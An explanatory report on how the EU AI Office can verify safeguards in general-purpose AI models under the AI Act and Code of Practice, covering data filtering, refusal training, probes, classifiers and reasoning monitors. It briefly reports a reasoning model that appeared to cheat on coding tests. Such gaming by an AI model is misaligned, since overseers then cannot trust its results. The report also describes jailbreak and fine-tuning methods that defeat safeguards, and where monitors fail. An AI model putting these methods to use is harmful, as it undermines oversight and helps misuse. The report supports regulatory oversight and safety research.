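# How the EU AI Office can check the safeguards in general-purpose AI models

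## The AI Office, the models it supervises and the parts of a model

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The Office works under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has had the power to demand documents from developers of these models, examine the models, order changes and impose fines.

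Much of this work concerns safeguards, which are any measures meant to keep a model from causing harm. They can be in the training data, the model itself or the service around it. The AI Office has to find out which of developers' many claims about their safeguards are true. How far it can do so depends partly on its legal position and partly on what a model is made of.

### A regulator inside the Commission

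The AI Office is legally part of the Commission. Article 3(47) of the Act defines "AI Office" as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. This wording comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Office's staff can therefore write the letters and study the answers, but only the Commission can take a formal decision against a company.

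The arrangement may change. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the Office has sufficient powers, and to report a year later on whether the EU needs a separate agency.

Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems rather than models. AI systems are roughly the finished products, such as a program that sorts job applications, a chatbot or the software in a surgical robot. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists four levels of risk for these systems, based on their use. National authorities supervise most of them, and Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one "market surveillance authority" for this purpose.

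If a firm in Lyon licenses a model from an American developer and builds a hiring tool on it, the French authority is responsible for the tool and the AI Office for the model. If the French authority suspects that the fault lies in the model, it cannot itself enforce the model rules against the developer. It can ask the Commission to use its powers where the authority's own work makes that necessary and proportionate (Article 88(2)).

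The national part of this structure is behind schedule. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to publish contact details for their authorities, but only eight had notified the Commission of a single point of contact by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This is a problem for the rules on high-risk systems, but it does little to delay the supervision of models, because the Commission's powers there do not depend on the national authorities.

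The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed who supervises some AI systems. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both, as with a developer's own chatbot. The Office also gained supervision of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National or other authorities still supervise several sensitive areas even where one company made both model and system, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products such as medical devices that have their own EU safety laws. Articles 75a to 75d give the Office separate powers over the systems it supervises, but these powers don't apply to the duties on models.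 The change matters for safeguards because a filter is often part of the chatbot rather than the model inside it, and one office now supervises both.

### Which models count

The Act's model rules bind the "provider", the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The provider can be based in any country. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, as companies in scope.

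Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and others must be able to integrate it into a variety of systems or applications. Such a model has typically learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, for instance by predicting the next word of a text, without humans labelling the answers. The definition applies whether the provider sells access to the model or offers it as a free download. It excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

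Within this group there is a smaller class with extra duties, the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Two further definitions stand behind the name:

- **Systemic risk** is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on them.
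- **High-impact capabilities** are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

Read literally, the second definition makes the class a moving one, since what counts as most advanced changes with every major release.

Under Article 51, a model enters the class if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

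Testing capabilities is slow and its results can be disputed, so the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (roughly, additions or multiplications) in total. A chip that performed 10^15 of these operations every second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand such chips running in parallel without a pause would need less than twelve days.

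The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. With the notification, it may argue that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the class. If a provider sends no notification, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the annex criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class (Article 52).

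The threshold is useful for sorting models because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone tests the model. But a developer with a more efficient training method could reach the same capabilities with less compute and stay below the threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold to allow for this, and until it does, it can designate such models individually. The threshold also cannot separate safe models from unsafe ones, because two training runs of the same size can produce one model that refuses to help with a biological weapon and another that helps.

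### The timetable

Under Article 113, the chapter with the providers' duties has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers of investigation and the article on fines for model providers did not apply until 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office made its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

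Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Article 111(3)). A model that first reached EU customers in July 2025 is therefore still in its transition period in December 2026. The provider of a model that arrived in September 2025 had to comply from the first day, although the Commission could not enforce the rules against it for the first eleven months. The extension matters less as providers replace their older models.

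The July 2026 amendments left these dates unchanged. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but did not delay the whole Act.

### The parts of a model, in one small network

A model is a long calculation. Real models involve billions of numbers, but a network small enough to work out by hand has the same parts.

Suppose a network decides whether to answer a request. It receives two numbers. The first, x1, is 1 if the request concerns a dangerous pathogen and 0 if it does not. The second, x2, is 1 if the request is for step-by-step instructions and 0 if it is not. The network then computes:

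h = max(0, a·x1 + b·x2 + c)

score = d·h + e

The expression "max(0, …)" turns any negative result into zero. If the score is above zero the network answers, and otherwise it refuses.

These two lines show the network's **architecture**, meaning which quantities it combines, in what order and by what kind of operation. The letters a to e are the **weights**. Engineers call c and e "biases", but the term "weights" commonly includes them too. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training examples. The value of h for one request is an **activation**, an intermediate number that exists only while the network processes that request.

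The network can have two sets of weights. In the first, a = 1, b = 1, c = −1, d = −2 and e = 1. The second is the same except that d = 2.

| Request | x1 | x2 | Activation h | Score, first weights | Score, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (answers) | 1 (answers) |
| How do I bake bread, step by step? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (answers) | 1 (answers) |
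| When did doctors first describe the pathogen? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (answers) | 1 (answers) |
| How do I grow the pathogen, step by step? | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 (refuses) | 3 (answers) |

With the first weights the network refuses the one dangerous request and answers the rest, while with the second it answers everything. Setting d to 0 and e to −1 makes it refuse every request. The architecture is the same in all three cases, so an inspector who had only the two formulas could not tell which network a company was running.

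The architecture does settle a few things. No choice of the five weights will make this network refuse the two requests with exactly one of the two features and answer the other two. Its decision depends on which side of a single cut-off the sum a·x1 + b·x2 + c falls. The sums for the two one-feature requests add up to the same total as the sums for the other two requests, so the cut-off cannot separate the first pair from the second. Documents on a large model's architecture can likewise establish, for example, that the model takes no images as input, or how much text it can process at once.

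But limits like these rarely decide whether a model is safe. A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of operations like the ones above, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. The same operations produce refusals, recipes and laboratory instructions, so an architecture that can support a model that refuses dangerous requests can also support one that answers them. A developer can also train a model that refuses such requests a little further until it stops refusing, without changing its architecture.

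The weights determine what the network computes, and anyone can check the result on paper when there are only five, but nobody can find out what a model with billions of weights will do by reading them. The activations in the table are also easier to interpret than real ones. The number h means "dangerous request" because the example was built that way. Nobody assigns meanings to the activations in a trained network, so researchers have to work them out afterwards.

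A clear activation can show that a model represents a danger internally, but it does not show that the model will refuse. On the dangerous request, h equals 1 under both sets of weights, so the second network represents the danger as well as the first, yet it gives that request its highest score.

The last part, the **serving software**, lies outside the network. These programs receive a request, add the provider's standing instructions, run the model and pass on the reply. Users almost always reach a model through them, and they usually contain the filters. Suppose the provider of the second network adds a rule to its serving software that discards the answer and sends a refusal whenever h is above 0.5. (A small program that reads activations in this way is an activation probe.) Users of the service now see the same four outcomes as users of the first network. But the weights are as unsafe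 as before, and anyone who obtains a copy and runs it without the filter gets the instructions for growing the pathogen. The provider could also switch the filter off overnight without changing the weights.

The Act distinguishes between these parts in Article 53(2), which exempts providers of models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties only if they publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Once a provider releases the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines without the provider's filters.

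## What safeguards the law requires and where they sit in a model

Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. It sets out what they have to achieve but leaves the technique to them, and does not mention weights, filters or training data. The AI Office therefore has no fixed list of safeguards to check. It has to find out which safeguards each provider has chosen, where they sit in the model or the service, and whether together they are good enough.

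### The four duties in Article 55

The full wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a page from a non-profit's online copy of the Act.

Point (a) requires the provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully.

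Point (b) requires the provider to "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. This is the legal basis for most safeguards. The risks can stem from the model's development, sale or use, so the duty begins before release. The article sets no required level of reduction, so a provider could read "mitigate" as requiring anything from a modest reduction to near-elimination.

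Point (c) requires the provider to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Point (d) requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The other safeguards partly depend on this security, because filters give no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

The law does not require a provider to build safeguards into the model's architecture, or into the model at all. One provider could train its model to refuse dangerous requests, another could put a filter in front of its model, and both might comply. If the AI Office thinks a provider should have used an activation probe, it has to argue that the risk is too high without one, because the missing probe is not in itself grounds for objection.

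This open wording has kept the law from going out of date. Two of the systems described below date from January 2026, well after the Act entered into force, and the Act covers them without amendment. But the open wording also means that the Office has to judge each provider's arrangement separately, often with evidence it can't compare across companies.

Under Article 55(2), a provider can rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

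### How the Code of Practice decides whether a risk is acceptable

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last covers the duties in Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains that chapter's text and a statement by the chairs of the drafting group, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties.

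The first six of the chapter's ten commitments cover the steps from identifying a risk to putting a safeguard in place. The other four deal mainly with reporting, documentation and responsibilities inside the company.

Under Commitment 1 the provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general document on how it handles systemic risk across its models. Commitment 2 requires it to identify the risks of each model. Four are compulsory:

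- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

The provider must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. Commitment 3 then requires it to analyse each risk, which includes running model evaluations and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

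Under Commitment 4, the provider decides whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, the provider defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Framework describes in general terms the safeguards required at each tier.

Suppose a provider sets two tiers for biological weapons. A model reaches the lower tier when it can answer questions about pathogens as well as a biology graduate can, and the higher tier when it can guide a novice through producing a known agent. The provider's new model passes the test for the lower tier but fails most of the tasks for the higher one. The provider then applies the lower tier's safeguards, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities the tests failed to bring out, later gains in capability, and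 users who get around the safeguards.

If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before it continues developing, selling or using the model.

The provider writes the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and chooses the safety margin, so a company can set a lax standard and easily meet it. The Code requires the provider to justify its criteria and give the AI Office the unredacted Framework, which lets the Office dispute the standard as well as the result. But the Code contains no figure for acceptable risk, and the Office would find it hard to refute a provider that calls its risk "moderate" and gives a reasonable-sounding argument for tolerating it.

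### Safety mitigations and security mitigations

Commitment 5 deals with safeguards against harmful behaviour and misuse. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "appropriate", which includes being sufficiently robust against people who try to defeat them by jailbreaking (wording a request so that it slips past the safeguards) or by fine-tuning (training the model further on a small set of examples). The measure lists eight kinds of safeguard, all of them as examples:

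- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse
- staging access to the model
- giving other companies tools to reduce the risk
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
- techniques for safe interaction between AI agents
- emerging methods, such as making a model's written reasoning more transparent

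Two further passages limit the provider's freedom. Measure 5.1 requires providers to take the release strategy into account, so a filter on the provider's own servers is a poor safeguard for a model that anyone can download. Under the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice. The AI Office can cite this passage against a provider whose methods have fallen behind.

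According to the recitals, the chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, but risk assessment and mitigation should cover the software around the model as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it. A filter in a chatbot can therefore count towards the safety of the model inside it.

Commitment 6 covers theft and unauthorised access, and reads much more like a checklist. The provider first sets a Security Goal naming the attackers it wants to withstand, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The glossary describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. The goal covers a foreign intelligence service only if the provider counts it among the "other expected threat actors".

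An appendix lists measures such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff, and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. A provider can replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same objective. An inspector can check many of these measures directly, which is rarely possible with the safety mitigations.

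Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, and it ends once the provider publishes its own model's weights or securely deletes them.

### Who has signed, and what a signature changes

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Meta declined to sign, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers of any general-purpose model may sign, so the 21 signatories include small firms that probably have no model in the systemic-risk class.

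Signing the Code mainly changes what the AI Office looks at. In its guidelines on the model rules, the European Commission (2025) says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. It may also treat commitments that a provider has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. But adherence to the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. Only adherence to a harmonised standard does, so it matters who writes that standard. MLex reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that leading AI companies are already pushing for industry-led safety standards.

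A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties as a signatory but has to explain more about how it meets them. The European Commission expects it to report its measures and show how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. In practice, the Code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Such a provider may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the Office will know less about how it works.

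Mätzler writes that the AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, showed that it expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had publicly explained how its safety work matches the Code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

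### In the training data

A provider's earliest chance to intervene is before training, when it can remove documents that would teach the model something dangerous. In the most detailed public test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, then tried to put the missing knowledge back.

The full filter had two stages. A program first checked every document against a list of terms typical of weapons-related biology and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the main training text with very little computation. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then judge the rest, so that ordinary biology articles might be kept. The stricter version skipped this second stage and removed everything the word list had caught, about 8.4%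 of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the second stage only in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The models had 6.9 billion weights each and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The researchers tested their knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Many of these questions were easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer gave 46% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore set aside questions that other models could guess without reading them, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance level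 in the harder format, but their general knowledge had not declined.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, adjusting the weights up to 10,000 times. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with any other safeguard in the comparison. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, so an evaluator with the weights of a model this size could repeat it in a day.

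Filtering failed when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the request. The filtered models used the passage about as well as the unfiltered ones. A model that can search the web may find such passages by itself, although a person with the same search tool could find them too.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to the models that the AI Office supervises, because they are much larger and might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data. Filtering suits dangers that depend on specific knowledge, but it is hard to say which documents a provider would remove to prevent manipulation or loss of control.

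Several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data by the time of the experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the effect. The AI Office therefore can't assess a developer's claim that it filters its training data without the filter and counts of what it removed.

### In the weights

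Refusal training does on a large scale what changing d from 2 to −2 would do in the small network of the previous section. The developer pairs dangerous requests with the refusals it wants, usually adds harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and adjusts the weights until the model responds accordingly. The model then declines dangerous requests itself, without a separate program. The change is spread over a great many weights, and nobody can identify which ones produce the refusals.

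Such training is cheap to run and works against casual misuse, but it is weaker against people who make an effort to get around it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they built other defences at Google DeepMind because current ways of training models to reject harmful requests are not robust enough.

Fine-tuning is the more serious problem for any model whose weights other people hold. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistant training within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. This is probably because the training mostly changes when a model shows an ability, without removing the ability.

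Some methods change how a model processes harmful requests, rather than only training it to refuse them. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that harmful requests produce different activations than before, which disrupts the processing of those requests, while activations for harmless text stay the same. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, circuit breaking kept models from using dangerous passages included in the request, which filtering could not do. But it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents could remove such a safeguard by accident. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking held up better than models with only one, but they still failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with a passage that contained the answer.

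### Activation probes

A probe leaves the model as it is and watches the activations for signs of a dangerous request. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model. In the small network it was a single number, but in a large model it can be thousands of numbers long. The list w has the same length and contains the probe's own weights, and b is a single number. To compute w·h, the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any total z into a score between 0 and 1.

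For example, a probe for three activations might have w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −2. A request that produces h = (2, 0, 1) gets a total of 3 + 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5 and a score of about 0.82. A second request, with h = (0, 2, 1), gets a total of −3.5 and a score of about 0.03. If the provider has set the threshold at 0.5, the service flags only the first request.

Developers find w and b by running the model on requests already labelled harmful or harmless, recording the activations, and adjusting the probe until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting probe is specific to that model. If the model's weights change, the same request can produce different activations, so the provider has to test the probe again and perhaps refit it.

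Probes are attractive because they use activations the model computes anyway. Researchers at Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored, with almost no extra computation.

How well a probe works depends on details of its design. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A model produces a new list of activations for every token, so a probe has to combine many scores into one. A linear probe that averaged the scores over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few harmful lines hardly change the average over several hundred thousand tokens. The researchers' preferred design, which takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed 3% of them. But it missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten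 as stories, while a full language model acting as the classifier missed 21% of those.

The best results came from a cascade, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. With about 8% of requests passed on, the cascade made fewer errors overall than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. However, the published error rates come from prepared test sets and do not measure how well the deployed probes perform.

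*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which also runs a probe on every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, where a probe and a separate classifier assess them together. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it checks the model's reply as well as the request. The researchers ran it on real traffic in "shadow" mode, which normally means scoring conversations without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. On a service with a million conversations a day, that is 500 flags instead of 3,800. In more than 1,700 hours of trying to get past the safeguards, no tester found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

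These figures all depend on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is reasonable when attacks are rare. A provider that worries more about annoying its customers could set the threshold higher and still truthfully say that it uses activation probes.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

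Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second program, usually another language model, can monitor this text and flag, for example, a plan to get around a restriction. This can catch problems that a filter on the final answer would miss, because the answer can look harmless even when the plan behind it is worrying.

OpenAI used this kind of monitoring to catch a reasoning model that appeared to be cheating on coding tests, according to Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site that credits *MIT Technology Review* for the story. This single example does not show how many cases a monitor misses.

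The method works only as long as the written steps reflect what actually leads to the answer, and nothing guarantees that they do. To address this, the Code suggests removing training data that might make a model's written reasoning unfaithful, and it lists reasoning that has become harder for people to read as something the AI Office should be told about. Some providers also hide the reasoning from users, so nobody outside the company can see what the monitor read. Signatories therefore have to give independent external evaluators access to the reasoning, where it exists, to support monitoring after release.

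### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate classifier that checks the text going into the model or coming out of it. Anthropic trained its first "Constitutional Classifiers" on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance.

That system had one classifier for requests and another for replies, and attackers learned to exploit the separation. They could scatter a forbidden question across several functions in computer code and ask the model to put it together, so that the request looked harmless. They could also have the model call the chemicals "food flavourings", so that the reply looked harmless. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the request while the model is still writing. Testers found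 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, which is less than half the rate. The new classifier needed about 50% more computing power, which the cascade with probes was meant to reduce.

Developers decide separately how to handle a request once it has been flagged. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into ones to allow, monitor or block. When a request triggers the biology safeguard, the service switches to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in August that an update had cut these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. The update was mainly meant to spare people with everyday health questions.

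The update came roughly two months after the public release, so the results of a June test of the biology safeguards would no longer apply to the service in August. The update may well have improved the service without making it less safe.

### Staged access and account checks

A provider can also limit who uses the model by keeping the weights on its own servers, opening the service to a few approved customers, monitoring their use, and widening access step by step. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models in 2026. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) recounts that the company, citing cyber risk, first gave access to a small number of selected organisations, then released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June.

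Account checks apply the same idea to individual users. The provider can ask for proof of identity or professional need, unlock sensitive uses for those who pass, and close accounts that break the rules. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining these checks with filtered training data, so that the model itself lacks the dangerous knowledge and only trusted users get a version connected to a database that contains it. Such checks apply to the person and not to the request, so an approved researcher can still misuse the model, as can someone who steals the researcher's password.

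### Evidence, and what remains after release of the weights

Where a safeguard sits largely determines what a provider can show the AI Office and whether the safeguard still protects anyone once other people have the weights. The table includes weight security because several other safeguards rely on it.

| Safeguard | Location | Evidence it leaves | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
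| Filtered training data | Training data, with its effect in the weights | The filter, counts and samples of removed documents, tests of what the model knows | Largely, in models of 6.9 billion weights; not if the user supplies the missing information |
| Refusal training and circuit breaking | Weights | Training examples, tests before and after training, the weights themselves | Only until someone fine-tunes the model, often for a few hundred steps or fewer |
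| Activation probe | Serving software, connected to the model's activations | The probe's weights, its threshold, logs of flagged requests | No, the new operator can leave it out |
| Reasoning monitor | Serving software | Stored reasoning, the monitor's instructions, records of alarms | No |
| Input and output filters | Serving software | The classifiers and their rules, thresholds, logs of blocked requests | No |
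| Staged access and account checks | The provider's accounts and contracts | Criteria for approval, account records, decisions to widen access | No |
| Security of the weights | The provider's computers and buildings | Register of copies, access logs, reports of outside security reviews | No, and the Code's commitment ends at that point |

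## Documents and requests for information

The easiest way to check a safeguard is to read what the provider has written about it, which takes a few officials and no access to the model. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep some documents, signatories of the Code's safety chapter must write many more, and the Commission can demand further information under Article 91.

### What providers must have on paper

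Article 53 requires a provider to draw up technical documentation on its model and keep it up to date, unless the open-source exemption applies. The documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The provider has to hand it over only on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, so the AI Office may never see documentation it doesn't ask for.

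Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Prighter's *Annex XI*, a copy of the text from a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, starts with general facts such as the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters (roughly, its weights). The provider must also describe its training methods and main design choices, where the data came from and how it filtered them, and how much computation and energy the training used. For a model with systemic risk, it must add its evaluation strategy and results and, where applicable, its adversarial testing, any fine-tuning, and how the software components around the model fit together. Those components can include filters outside the network.

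The annex requires all this only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a provider can dispute how much detail it must give. It might consider it enough to write that it "filtered the training data for hazardous biology", without giving the word list or the number of documents it removed.

Signatories of the Code's safety chapter also write a Safety and Security Framework. The chapter's text, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, requires the Framework to set out risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, when during development the provider runs lighter tests, and who in the company is responsible for which risks. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Each new version of the Framework needs a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The changelog could be the most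 useful page for a regulator, because it can show that a company relaxed a standard shortly before releasing a model that would have failed it.

The Model Report covers a single model. Under Commitment 7 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the provider explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It describes all its safety and security mitigations and the limitations of the safety mitigations. It reports the evaluation results, how it scored them, how it tried to bring out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can check whether answers the provider scored as harmless really were.

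| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Information on capabilities and limitations | Companies that want to build the model into their products | When they plan to integrate it |
| Summary of the training data | The public | By the model's release |
| Safety and Security Framework | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Within five business days of its confirmation, which must come at least two weeks before release |
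| Model Report | AI Office; the public may get a summary | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim report first |

The last two rows apply only to signatories. Other providers of models with systemic risk have no fixed format and no comparable deadlines for showing how they meet Article 55.

### How a request under Article 91 works

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of questions and answers, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient. Article 91 also allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" before it sends a request for information, but does not require one.

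The Commission issues requests for information. According to its *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can ask for the documentation under Articles 53 and 55 and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. For a filter, this could include the classifier's rules, its threshold, and a history of when engineers changed either. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs information for its own work.

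The provider's legal representatives must answer the request. Lawyers may answer for them, but the provider remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong.

The consequences of not answering at all are less clear. The requests of August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under some other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act for online platforms, the Commission can send either a simple request, where the company risks a fine only for a wrong answer, or a request by formal decision, where it also risks a fine for not answering. Article 91 does not make this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so the wording of the Act allows a fine for ignoring even a simple request. In practice, the Commission seems to be working in two steps. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler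 leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the company risks a fine for not responding.

The Act sets no standard deadline for answering a request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed procedure, under which the time limit starts on the next working day. The provider can ask for an extension before the deadline but has to give reasons, and the Commission considers whether a delay would harm the investigation. The provider must submit its answer digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which shows who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the contents are true.

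A provider that gives a wrong answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as for other infringements. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake by a careful company should not lead to a fine.

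The Commission has five years from the offence to impose the fine. Each further step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. If a provider sends a misleading answer in September 2026 and the Commission sends it another request on the matter in 2030, the deadline moves to 2035, and further steps could extend it to September 2036. The long period matters because evidence that a document was false may come from a leak or a former employee years later.

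### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. The later dates in the press refer to public statements. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, spoke to Euractiv about the requests for an article of 26 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), published the same day, cited a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) carried a written statement by Virkkunen on 1 September. All these reports almost certainly describe the same round of requests.

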